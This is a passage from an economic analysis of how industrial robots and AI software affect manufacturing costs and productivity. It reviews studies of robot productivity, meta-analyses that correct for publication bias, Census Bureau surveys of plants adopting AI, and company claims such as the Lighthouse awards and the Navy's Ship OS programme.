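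Reaching the 38 percent would take much more than robots in factories. By Thomas's figures for 2022, manufacturers produced only 55 percent of the American value added in manufactured goods. Mining produced about 8 percent, as did professional and business services, and wholesalers produced nearly as much, followed by finance and property, farming, and transport. Foreign producers supply 12.9 percent of the goods and services that American manufacturers buy, and 14.7 percent of those bought by makers of machinery, electronics and vehicles, according to Thomas's page *U.S. Production*, updated in November 2026. American policy cannot subsidise robots in the foreign plants that supply parts.

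A factory owner also can't save a supplier's wages by buying robots for its own plant. The supplier has to automate and then pass on the savings. Suppliers with many competitors usually do pass them on, but a company that is the only source of a part has less reason to. A firm that automates only its final plant therefore saves the 9 percent, minus the cost of the robots, and depends on its suppliers for the rest.

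### Whose pay software reaches first

Many manufacturing employees don't work in production. In 2023, production occupations accounted for 36.6 percent of the 15.6 million people employed in American manufacturing, according to the official household survey that Thomas cites. Another 7.8 percent moved materials or drove, and 4.4 percent did installation, maintenance and repair. Managers, business and finance staff, engineers and other professionals, sales staff and office workers made up 47 percent.

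Desk workers also earn more. In the Census figures for 2001, employees other than production workers were 29 percent of the workforce but received 42 percent of the pay, about $54,000 each compared with $31,000 for production workers. If their share of pay was the same in 2021, they received about 6.5 of the 15.5 cents. AI software can already do some of the work of the engineers, planners, buyers and schedulers in this group without robots. If it saved a third of the group's hours and cost nothing, the product would be about 2 percent cheaper. There would be similar savings in suppliers' offices, and more from the consultants, designers and accountants whom manufacturers hire.

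Toolmakers do both kinds of work. They make the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape and hold parts, and official statistics count them as production workers. Software can help design a die and write the instructions for the machine that cuts it, but somebody still has to fit the die, test it and correct it by hand.

The pay of engineers and planners is a poor measure of what better engineering is worth, because their decisions affect the much larger bill for materials and machines. Thomas cites estimates that American makers of discrete goods, such as cars and appliances, lose $245 billion a year to downtime and $32 billion to $59 billion to defects. Together, these losses equal about half of what all production workers earned in 2021, using the estimate that their pay is 9 cents per dollar shipped. About 15 percent of the steel that mills sell to manufacturers ends up as scrap. Cutting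 the bill for materials and parts by a tenth would save more than 5 cents per dollar shipped, as much as replacing over half of all production workers at no cost. No factory could eliminate all of this waste, and running machines for more hours has limits, but software that helps engineers cut scrap could save more on materials than on wages.

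## How much have industrial robots raised productivity?

Economists' estimates of how much industrial robots raise productivity have shrunk over about ten years of research. The first large study attributed about a sixth of labour productivity growth in 17 countries to robots. Other researchers then corrected its comparisons and halved the estimate, and a later review of 85 studies put the average effect close to zero. Studies of individual manufacturers, however, still find large gains at firms that buy robots. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some of a firm's gains come from taking business from its rivals.

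### The first estimate

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) combined the IFR's robot counts with data on output and hours worked in 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Most of the industries were in manufacturing, but they also included farming, mining, construction, utilities, and education and research. For each industry in each country, they calculated the increase in robots per million hours worked, then checked whether productivity grew faster where the increase was larger.

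Industries that are doing well can afford more robots, so Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, looked for instruments, meaning influences on robot purchases that have no other connection with productivity. They built two from American data for 1980, before robots were common. The first was the share of an industry's hours that went to jobs robots could later take over, such as welding. The second was how much of its work consisted of reaching for and handling objects. Industries with a lot of such work had a reason to buy robots once prices fell, whether or not business was good. Graetz and Michaels estimate that robot prices fell by around 80 percent after adjusting for quality. They also checked that industries with many replaceable jobs had not been growing faster before robots arrived.

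They concluded that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 percent over the whole period. They likened this to the contribution of railways in the nineteenth century, although robots made up only a little over 2 percent of the capital stock. They also found signs that each additional robot added less than the one before.

The robot industry still relies on this estimate. IFR's *The Impact of Robots* (2026), a position paper from August, calls the study "the key reference" on the subject and says robots account for roughly 10 percent of GDP growth in advanced economies. But the estimate covers a period that ended in 2007, and economists have since found a problem with how it was made.

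### Car plants compared with schools

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner reran the original analysis using code that Graetz and Michaels had given them. In the published version, *Robots at work?* (2024), keeping only the industries that use robots halved the effect on labour productivity and changed the effect on wages from clearly positive to clearly negative. The halved productivity effect was statistically significant only after they adjusted for the make-up of the workforce, such as workers' ages.

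The industries they removed had almost no robots, as these figures from the revised working paper of December 2021 show:

| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Robots per million hours, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and other transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 |
| Electronics | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| Paper | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Education and research | 0.02 | 0.08 |
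| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Industries without robots are a useful control group only if they resemble the industries under study in everything except robots. Suppose that output per hour rises by 40 percent in car plants, 35 percent in paper mills and 5 percent in schools, and that only the car plants buy many robots. Robots then seem to have added 35 percentage points if car plants are compared with schools, but only 5 if they are compared with paper mills. Paper mills are the better comparison because, like car plants, they sell goods in world markets and face foreign price competition, while schools serve their own country.

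Graetz and Michaels made the problem worse by ranking industries by how many robots they had added and using the rank instead of the number. According to Bekhtiar and colleagues' first draft, from February 2021, the difference between the 5th percentile of the ranking and the middle was 0.087 robots per million hours, while the difference between the middle and the 95th percentile was 7.8, about 90 times as large. The ranking treated the two differences as equal, so small differences among industries with hardly any robots counted as much as the difference between an ordinary factory and a car plant.

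A better approach is to compare the same industry across countries, such as French carmakers with Italian ones. The instruments can't be used for this, because they come from American data and give every country's car industry the same value. The first draft made this comparison without instruments. When all industries were compared together, moving from the bottom of the robot ranking to the top was associated with a near doubling of output per hour. Within each industry, the gain fell to about 32 percent and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

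One of the two instruments also failed. Within manufacturing, industries whose work involved more reaching and handling in 1980 later bought fewer robots. The instrument had predicted robot purchases only because factory workers handle more objects than workers in sectors such as education.

The evidence for the years after 2008 neither confirms the earlier productivity gains from robots nor shows that they ended, although people sometimes cite this research as showing that they did. The first draft reported no significant effects for 2008 to 2015, but it lacked the workforce data for those years that had made the effect visible in the earlier period. The revised draft covered 2010 to 2015 and found effects of about the same size as before, but the estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

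In the revised draft, robots' total contribution to productivity is about a third lower when the sample includes only the industries that use them. That would reduce the estimate from 0.36 percentage points a year to about 0.24, which is still not trivial.

Even that may be too much to credit to the robots. Manufacturing and mining industries added an average of 1.8 robots per million hours, and a million hours is about 500 full-time workers. To make 500 workers 5 percent more productive, each robot would have to add as much output as 14 people. After the correction, it would still have to add as much as nine. A robot can work faster than a person and through the night, but the output of nine people is a lot for an average machine. The estimates probably also include the benefits of other changes that factories made at the same time, such as better layouts.

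### What 85 studies add up to

Many economists have repeated the exercise with other countries, years and methods. Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected 1,849 estimates from 85 of these studies and found a very small effect, although Schneider works at Goethe University Frankfurt and at VDMA, the German machine builders' association, whose industry would benefit from a large one.

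Counting results gives a favourable picture. Some 57 percent of the estimates are positive and statistically significant, 3 percent are negative and significant, and the rest are too uncertain to call. But a count ignores the size of the effects. The studies also measure robots and productivity in different units, so Schneider converted every estimate into a partial correlation coefficient (PCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely productivity follows robot use when other factors are held constant:

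PCC = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), and *df*, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations minus the number of other factors in the calculation. A result that just passes the usual test of significance has a *t* of about 2. With 100 degrees of freedom, that gives a PCC of 0.2. With 3,000, it gives less than 0.04, because a much weaker relationship can reach significance in a large sample. By a convention in economics, a PCC must be at least 0.07 to count as a small effect.

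| How the average is calculated | Average PCC |
|---|---|
| All estimates count equally | 0.093 |
| Precise estimates count for more | 0.010 |
| Also corrected for publication bias | 0.007 |

Studies with little data are noisy, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If researchers publish all of them, the high and low results cancel out. If they leave disappointing results unpublished, the remaining noisy studies will be too optimistic on average, while large, precise studies will hardly change because their results were close to the truth anyway. Schneider therefore plotted each result against its margin of error, drew the line that best fits the points, and took the line's value at zero margin of error as the corrected estimate.

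The published results also bunch just above the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if researchers tried different calculations until one gave a significant result. In one model of the publication process, a significant positive result was almost 20 times as likely to be published as a significant negative one. In another version of the model, it was about six times as likely. Different correction methods gave average PCCs from 0.002 to 0.044, all below the threshold for a small effect.

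Noisy studies could report higher results for a reason other than publication bias. Studies of whole countries or industries have few observations, but they also average out differences between individual firms, so productivity may follow robot use more closely in their data. Schneider tested this by separating studies of firms from studies of industries and places. Both groups showed publication bias, and the corrected average was 0.0075 for firms and 0.0115 for industries and places.

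A more serious objection is that a PCC measures how closely productivity tracks robot use, not how much productivity rises. Suppose 1 percent of firms in a survey use robots and are 20 percent more productive as a result. If firms' productivity typically varies by 50 percent for other reasons, the PCC is only about 0.04. That is below the threshold for a small effect, even though a manager would be very pleased with a 20 percent gain.

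Schneider's figures address part of this objection. In 977 of the estimates, researchers measured both robots and productivity in percentage terms, so the results show the size of the gain directly. After correction, doubling the number of robots raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. In the period that Graetz and Michaels studied, the number of robots per hour worked rose by about 150 percent on average, which at this rate would have raised productivity by 0.3 percent rather than 5 percent. However, the average effect of doubling is a poor guide to the effect of a firm's first robot, because going from zero robots to one is not a doubling.

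### Why each new robot may add less

Several of Schneider's results suggest that returns fall as factories add robots. Estimates based mainly on data from before 2008 are higher than later ones, and estimates rise slightly when researchers leave out the plants or industries with the most robots. Studies limited to industry find smaller effects than studies of the whole economy, even though factories have most of the robots. Two studies that Schneider cites fit this pattern. Almeida and Sequeira extended the Graetz and Michaels analysis to 2017 and found that the gains fell markedly after 2008. Park and colleagues found no evidence that robots directly raised productivity in South Korea, which has more robots per worker than any other country.

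The most likely reason is that firms automate the easiest jobs first. Once robots do the welding and heavy lifting, automating the remaining jobs is harder and saves less. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace workers without being much better or cheaper. The bracket factory's two robots are an example, since they cost as much as the workers they replaced. Managers can also automate too much. After Tesla put too many robots on the Model 3 assembly line, Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake".

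A more hopeful explanation is the J-curve, in which gains are delayed because firms have bought robots but not yet finished reorganising around them. Steam power gives this some historical support, since it made its largest contribution to growth roughly a century after its invention. If delay were the main problem, returns should have risen after 2008 as the early buyers finished adjusting, but Schneider found that they fell. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a fast-growing stock of robots always includes many new ones whose owners are still adjusting.

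Better data probably wouldn't eliminate the decline in the gain per robot. The IFR counts a robot from 1993 and a new one as one unit each, although the new one can do more. Total robot capability has therefore grown faster than the number of robots, so the gain per unit of capability has fallen even more than the gain per robot.

### Why firms can gain while their industry doesn't

Studies of individual firms find much larger gains from robots. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. According to their 2019 working paper, firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years, and labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that French manufacturers increased their value added and productivity and hired more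 people after adopting robots.

The Spanish output figure isn't a productivity gain, because a firm that hires more people and buys more machines will produce more. Adopters were also outperforming other firms before they bought robots. Koch and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could see, but no study in Schneider's collection assigned robots to firms at random.

Even a perfectly measured gain at one firm may come at the expense of others. Suppose two bracket factories each make 100,000 brackets a year with ten workers. One buys robots cheap enough that it can cut its price, and takes a quarter of the other's orders. The second factory lays off two workers, and customers still buy 200,000 brackets in total.

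| | Each factory before | Factory with robots | Factory without | Both together after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets per year | 100,000 | 125,000 | 75,000 | 200,000 |
| Workers | 10 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Brackets per worker | 10,000 | 12,500 | 9,375 | 11,111 |

An economist who compares the two factories afterwards will find that the one with robots makes 67 percent more brackets, and 33 percent more per worker. But the industry's total output hasn't changed, and its output per worker has risen by only 11 percent, before counting the cost of the robots. Both per-worker figures are correct, but only the industry-wide one measures what the country has gained.

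Something similar happened in France and Spain. French firms that adopted robots increased their workers' total hours by 10.9 percent, but a 20-point rise in robot use across an industry was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in the industry's employment, according to the robotics news site Robohub. In Spain, Koch and colleagues found substantial job losses at firms without robots. They consider this shift good for productivity because workers moved to better firms. The gain is real but much smaller than the growth of the firms that adopted robots.

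Only 598 of the 55,390 French firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those 598 employed a fifth of manufacturing workers. If firms with a fifth of the workers become 10 percent more productive, the industry gains about 2 percent, before subtracting any losses at their rivals. The French and Spanish studies have average PCCs of 0.011 and 0.022, far below Schneider's threshold for a small effect.

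Low adoption could also mean that most of the gains are still to come. In Germany, which has one of the highest robot densities in the world, only about 8 percent of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018. But the remaining plants tend to be smaller and less productive, and it is unclear how much they would gain. Schneider found smaller gains among the less productive half of robot users, and the smallest in the least productive quarter. Almeida and Sequeira, however, compared industries across countries and found larger gains where productivity was lower.

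For a country trying to close the manufacturing gap, it matters which country the losing factory is in. If the second bracket factory is in Ohio, the United States gains a little productivity, but if it is in China, American bracket output rises by a quarter. Winning business from foreign factories is the best argument for robots as a competitive tool, and estimates of industry-wide productivity can miss much of this gain. But Chinese factories can also use robots to win business from American ones, and they install about nine times as many a year.

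### Jobs and wages

If robots had replaced workers on a large scale, the effect should appear in employment figures. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of the effect on employment and 195 of the effect on wages, from 33 studies, and found a minimal overall effect. The effect on jobs or wages was negative in some settings, including the United States and manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) examined 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers and found no economically significant effect for any group of countries or workers.

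In an earlier version of their study, Guarascio and colleagues found that publication bias in research on how robots affect workers favours negative results, especially for wages. Researchers who study productivity tend to publish positive results, so both groups have made the effects of robots look larger than they are. After correction for this bias, the averages are consistent, since robots that added little to output per worker are unlikely to have put many people out of work.

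These results also weaken the argument that robots have already proved able to make up for a worker shortage. It has more support in the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment fell between 1990 and 2007 in places more exposed to robots. But a factory owner who can't find welders would care less about a national average than whether a robot can do the welding, and robots clearly can do repetitive welds.

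### What carries over to AI

Nearly all of these studies measure robots that repeat programmed movements, not machines that can handle varying parts. Almost two thirds of Schneider's estimates use data centred on 2007 or earlier.

The number of jobs robots can do matters as much as how well they do them. American factories have about one robot for every 33 workers. If each robot does the work of two people, output per worker is only 6 percent higher than it would be without robots. With one robot for every three workers, it would be 67 percent higher. Studies of factories with few robots can't rule out the larger gain, which is a sound reason to expect more from AI-driven robots than from earlier ones.

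The drop in unit costs also depends on how much cheaper the robots are than the workers they replace. AI could help by letting robots do more jobs and by making each robot cheaper to set up.

AI might therefore weaken one cause of diminishing returns, the rising cost of automating irregular work. It does less about the others, because a factory with better robots still has to rearrange its line, train people to maintain the machines and find customers for the extra output. Well-run firms will probably do this sooner, and the first AI-driven robots will go to the jobs that suit them best, so early results may be better than later ones.

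Early estimates of a new technology's effects are especially uncertain. Polák reviewed research on computers, adding newer studies and correcting for publication bias, and found an effect on firms' productivity less than a tenth the size that an earlier review had found. The first studies of AI-driven robots could be too optimistic for the same reason, or too pessimistic if they cover only the costly early years.

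## What happens when a factory adopts AI software?

In the largest study, American factories that used more AI in 2021 were slightly less productive than similar factories that used less. Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 went on to grow a little faster than other firms. This fits the J-curve, but the recovery was small, and the data end before companies began using language models like those behind ChatGPT. Newer surveys show more manufacturers using AI, though mostly outside production.

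### What the software does

Most industrial AI predicts something from data the factory already collects. The company examples below come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Lighthouse Network 2025* (2025), which announces awards to factories that use digital technology well.

- Inspection. Cameras photograph each part, and a model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts flags the defects. The Taiwanese chip maker UMC credits AI defect analysis with helping to raise its yield, the share of its output that works, to 97 percent.
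- Maintenance. Sensors record vibration or temperature, and software estimates when a bearing or motor will fail, so that mechanics can replace it during a planned stop.
- Scheduling. Software decides which orders run on which machines, and when. A Hindustan Unilever plant in India cut the period in which its production plan was frozen from 14 days to one.
- Process control. Software adjusts settings such as heat or speed as conditions change. A car parts factory in Morocco uses it to cope with natural gas of uneven quality in its furnaces.
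- Language-model assistants. These answer a technician's questions about a fault, draft a production plan or write the code that tells a machine how to move. Valeo's camera factory in Shenzhen uses generative AI for troubleshooting.

Training an inspection system costs about the same whether the plant makes ten thousand parts or ten million, so large plants with long runs of identical products have the most to gain. A job shop, which makes small batches to order, may never collect enough pictures of any one part to train a system. Pretrained models could change this, because the buyer would not pay for most of the training.

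A big improvement in one job usually leads to a smaller one for the whole plant. Emirates Global Aluminium reported that it halved its downtime, but its overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how close machines come to their best possible output, rose by only 12 percent. That gain followed more than 80 digital projects, not all of which used AI.

### The Census Bureau's surveys

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of AI on whole plants. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau, which can link survey answers to confidential business records. The latest version, from December 2025, is still marked preliminary.

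The researchers used two surveys. In the first, about 55,000 manufacturing firms reported whether they used AI in 2017, and the researchers linked the answers to the firms' results in 2012 and 2017 and to their growth until 2021. In the second, plant managers described AI use at about 28,500 plants in 2021. The law required them to answer, and 68 percent did. The average plant in this group had about 170 employees and was 29 years old.

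The 2021 survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Managers answered questions about six activities, from scheduling and quality control to sales forecasting, and then about a list of technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. Asking about both helped to include managers who knew that their maintenance software used AI but wouldn't have called it machine learning. The researchers counted ordinary statistical forecasting separately, and 65 percent of plants used it.

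Only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI, and it covered about 8 percent of production. When asked what had prevented or delayed AI use, 43 percent of managers named cost, 28 percent saw no use for it, 12 percent cited a lack of expertise, and 1 percent cited uncertainty about regulation. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and found that bigger plants and those with structured production management were more likely to use AI, but plants that had been more productive beforehand were not.

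### How much productivity fell

McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and measured differences between plants in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). They therefore compare plants that use much more AI with plants that use less, and the results change sharply depending on the method.

| Comparison | Difference for one standard deviation more AI use |
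|---|---|
| Plants of any size and industry | Value added about 10% higher |
| Plants of similar size and industry | No clear difference |
| Also adjusting for management, skills, age, machinery and other factors | TFP 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | TFP about 2% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having expertise | TFP about 44% lower |

A software vendor could find an impressive gain in the first row. AI users produce more because they are larger and own more machines. After adjusting for those differences, the gain disappears and then becomes a small loss. If the bracket factory's value added fell by 1.33 percent with the same people and machines, its unit cost would rise from $18 to about $18.13.

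Even a small loss is surprising, because well-run firms tend to adopt first, which should have made AI look better than it was. To correct for this bias more fully, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as Graetz and Michaels did for robots. Their variable was whether a manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. They argue that this lack makes AI harder to adopt but has little to do with how well a plant otherwise runs, because most managers got their jobs before AI skills mattered.

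Plants without this obstacle used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and their value added per worker was about 6 percent lower. If the extra AI caused the whole difference, an increase of a full standard deviation, about 12 times as large, would cut value added per worker by more than half. The same calculation for TFP gives the loss of 44 percent. That loss would raise the bracket's cost to nearly $26, and the average plant would lose about $11 million, roughly its entire annual profit.

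### Why 44 percent is not the typical loss

The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI solely because they happened to have the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. A company that expected large gains would have hired experts if it had none, so this method leaves out the plants best suited to AI. The plants it covers were less likely than average to keep digital records, so they probably had poor data to train on. They were also less likely to share a site with their company's headquarters. McElheran and colleagues say the loss does not represent digitally advanced firms, but they think it reflects a real risk for the rest.

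The estimate multiplies a small difference by 12, which also multiplies any error in it. Managers who complain about missing AI expertise may be the ambitious ones who have looked into AI seriously. If that alone made their plants 3 percent more productive, about half of the estimated loss in value added per worker would have nothing to do with AI.

McElheran and colleagues looked for this problem in job shops and in firms with a single plant, where having the expertise made no difference to AI use. Plants without the obstacle should then be no less productive than the others, and the differences were small, at 1 to 2 percent. However, the margins of error are wide enough to include 6 percent, so the test is reassuring but not decisive. The headline figure has also changed. MIT Sloan's article *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, based on an earlier version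 of the paper, put the loss at around 60 percentage points.

A similar calculation gave a gain of about 7 percent at plants whose managers said AI was in wide use, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A loss of 1 to 2 percent is therefore the better estimate for an ordinary plant. The true loss may be somewhat larger, because managers' imprecise answers about AI tend to pull such estimates towards zero.

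### What goes wrong on the factory floor

The researchers could see some of the disruption directly. AI use led plants to hold more unfinished stock, buy more robots and employ fewer people. The researchers measured all three effects with the same instrument, so their sizes, such as a workforce more than 40 percent smaller, apply to the same unusual plants. The directions of the effects are more informative than their sizes.

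Many American factories follow lean production, a system developed at Toyota in which workers keep few half-finished parts between stations so that faults show up quickly. But when a plant installs an AI system it doesn't yet trust, it has reason to keep spare parts on hand or run the old line as a backup. Process-control software can also waste output while it learns, because it has to try settings that may be worse than the current ones. And if AI speeds up one station, the next may need a robot to keep up.

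Plants at least 25 years old accounted for most or all of the loss. These plants also gave up some management routines. Their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer employees knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues cite an earlier study of an American car plant, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to fix the process for everyone doing the same job. A plant that drops such routines when it installs software loses a way of collecting process knowledge, which the software may not replace.

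They estimated how much this matters by multiplying the fall in management practices at older plants by the effect of such practices on productivity, as measured in an experiment in Indian factories. The result was a productivity loss of 32 percent, compared with a total loss of 68 percent at those plants, so they attribute about half of the total to lost routines.

The share of the loss due to lost routines depends on the order of counting, because losses compound. If lost routines come first, they take a plant from 100 to 68, which is 32 of the 68 points lost in total. If they come last, they take it from 47 to 32, only 15 points. In proportional terms, they account for about a third of the loss. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) gives the same share. Either way, a manager can avoid some of the loss without great expense by keeping the daily meetings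 and whiteboards.

Losses also depended on business strategy. Firms that put more emphasis on new products and new markets lost less than half as much as others, but competing on low prices did not reduce losses. Makers of standard goods who hope AI will help them match Chinese prices are closer to the firms that competed on price.

### The rise after the dip

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8 percent, revenue by 0.5 percent and output per worker by 0.3 percent. Manufacturing employment as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent over the same period, so AI had not led these firms to shrink in the longer run.

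The gain was larger at young firms. McElheran and colleagues estimate roughly 2 percent more growth in output per worker for a firm in about its first year. In their formula, the extra growth shrinks steadily with age, to 0.8 percent for a ten-year-old firm, 0.3 percent for a 25-year-old one and zero by the mid-forties. Old plants also gained indirectly when their owner used AI elsewhere. Plants without AI had about 40 percent higher output per worker if other plants in the same firm used it, though that figure also comes from the instrument method and should be read with the same caution.

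The J-curve's upturn is rather small in these results. In the same survey of firms, TFP fell by about 2 percent between 2012 and 2017, and output per worker then recovered by 0.3 percent by 2021. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the average early adopter probably hadn't recovered its lost productivity after four years.

McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that even the small gain may be too high. They could only follow firms that survived, so the growth figures leave out any that failed partly because of AI. They also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't tell when the gains begin to exceed the losses. Confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing results for each use, so the study doesn't show whether scheduling software pays off sooner than camera inspection.

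The age of the data matters most, because managers answered the second survey before the first widely used language models appeared in late 2022. A model that can read a maintenance manual and write machine code without special training might lower the cost of adoption, which was the obstacle managers named most often. It might also be useful to the 28 percent who saw no use for AI. Having such a model would not by itself lead supervisors to trust its advice, reduce the stock of spare parts or keep the whiteboard meetings going. The dip might therefore be shallower today, but there is little reason to expect it to disappear.

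### Who uses AI now

No newer survey of manufacturers is as detailed as the one from 2021. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms about AI every two weeks, but it changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. Now it asks about use in any business function, including marketing and email.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, shows that changing the question had a bigger effect in manufacturing than in the other large industries it compared. Reported AI use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent. That implies a rise from just under 5 percent to about 12 percent, so roughly three in five manufacturers that now report using AI would probably have answered no to the old question.

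| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Manufacturing plants | Any use on a detailed list | 22.8% |
| Late 2025, old question | Manufacturing firms | Producing goods or services | about 5% |
| Late 2025, new question | Manufacturing firms | Any business function | about 12% |
| November 2025 | Manufacturing workers | Generative AI at work | about 40% |

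The first two rows show lower adoption after 2021 because the surveys measured it differently, not because adoption collapsed. Plant managers who go through a detailed list remember more uses than someone answering a single question for the whole firm. Large firms, which own many plants, are also more likely to use AI, so the share of plants using it is higher than the share of firms. The last row, calculated from the growth rates Allen gives, includes engineers and office staff as well as production workers.

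*AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), an article about an analysis by the software vendor Digit, reports that the share of manufacturers using AI rose from 1.8 percent in September 2023 to 13.9 percent in February 2026. That would be nearly an eightfold rise, but the first figure comes from the narrowly worded question and the second from the broadly worded one. On the narrow question alone, the share rose from 1.8 to just under 5 percent in about two years, which is still fast growth.

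Manufacturers remain behind the average firm in using AI. By early May 2026, 19.8 percent of all American firms and 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a bureau survey to find which parts of the business used AI. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent of firms using AI, while production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. Only about 10 percent of firms responded to this survey, and they may not resemble the rest.

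Firms that used AI more widely also reported better business performance, according to the summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). This is only a correlation, and it covers all industries, not just manufacturing. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

### The largest companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (November 2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues studied the biggest American companies from 2016 to 2025, a period that includes the years since language models arrived. They collected the passages about AI in the companies' annual reports and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI built into the whole business). They chose these reports because American law forbids companies to make materially misleading statements in them.

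By 2025, 21 percent of the companies scored 4 or 5, but two thirds of those were technology firms. Only 6 percent of capital goods makers, such as machinery and aircraft manufacturers, scored that high, and no materials producers did.

Yu and colleagues found no meaningful gain in productivity, measured as revenue per employee. Outside the technology sector, companies exploring or testing AI had revenue per employee about 4 percent lower than would have been expected without it. Companies that used AI in production or throughout the business showed no clear difference. Profit margins were about 3 percentage points lower during testing and 13 points higher with full integration. But only 19 companies outside technology had reached full integration, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused any of these differences.

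This is weak evidence about factories, because few of the heavy users make physical goods. Revenue per employee also rises when a company starts buying parts it used to make. The scores depend on what companies choose to write, and Apple got the lowest possible score every year. The study does weaken the idea that productivity gains only needed better AI, since language models improved rapidly for three years without yet producing a visible rise in output per worker at companies with plenty of money to spend on them.

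### Checking the success stories

Companies claim far larger gains than these studies found. The best-known collection of such claims comes from the Global Lighthouse Network, which the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey founded in 2018. The World Economic Forum said its January 2025 winners had raised labour productivity by an average of 53 percent and cut conversion costs, the cost of turning materials into products, by 26 percent. If the bracket factory cut its conversion costs by that much, its $10 of labour and machine costs would fall to $7.40 and the bracket would cost $15.40.

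The announcement gives no common starting date for the improvements and no comparison with similar plants. It credits "various digital solutions", so how much of the improvement came from AI is unknown. Many winners installed 40 or more of these solutions at once. Some were also growing quickly, such as a Siemens factory that won a sustainability award and had increased its throughput by 145 percent. Growth alone can raise output per worker.

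A bigger problem is that companies apply for the award and a panel picks the most impressive cases, so the average covers only winners. According to McKinsey's *The continuing evolution of the Global Lighthouse Network* (2026), independent experts from industry and universities choose the winners, and the factories' outside advisers have no influence on the choice. But McKinsey sells advice on this kind of transformation, and the network's advisory board includes Siemens and Schneider Electric, both of which had sites among the January 2025 winners.

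The network had 238 sites by July 2026, while the United States alone has roughly 300,000 manufacturing plants. These few hundred winners could average a 53 percent gain while ordinary adopters average a loss of 1 or 2 percent. A fairer test would follow the factories that applied and narrowly missed an award. The winners show that some plants can make large improvements with digital tools. China had 101 of the winning plants by January 2026, according to TMTPost's *China Tops Global Lighthouse Factory Rankings, WEF Says* (2026).

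More specific claims can be just as hard to interpret. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes an assembly line where software gave ordinary robot arms 3D vision, which raised capacity per shift by 50 percent and labour efficiency by 30 percent. Extra capacity lowers the cost of each item only if the factory can sell the extra output. If labour efficiency means output per hour worked, the line would need about 15 percent more hours of labour than before to run at its new capacity.

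The most prominent American example is Ship OS, a $448 million programme the US Navy announced in December 2025, which uses Palantir's software to connect data from submarine builders, shipyards and suppliers. *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) reports that the companies will keep their existing systems, and Ship OS will combine their data into a single view of production. The Navy says that in trials at the submarine builder Electric Boat, the software cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, reviews of materials went from weeks to under an hour.

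These figures come from the customer and measure planning time. The trials saved hundreds of hours of labour, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*. Even 1,000 hours at $100 an hour would be worth $100,000, so the programme would need to repeat that saving about 4,500 times to cover its price. The programme's value has to come mainly from finishing submarines sooner.

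That is possible, because delays are expensive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Navy lost 15,000 operational days to late submarine maintenance over ten years (Peck, 2026, *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*). The Navy spent an estimated $3.4 billion over that time on crews and boats that could not operate. If better planning avoided about an eighth of a similar bill, it would pay for Ship OS. A planner who can redo a schedule in ten minutes can respond the same day when a part arrives late, which might prevent some delays. Faster planning will help less if the yard is short of parts or welders.

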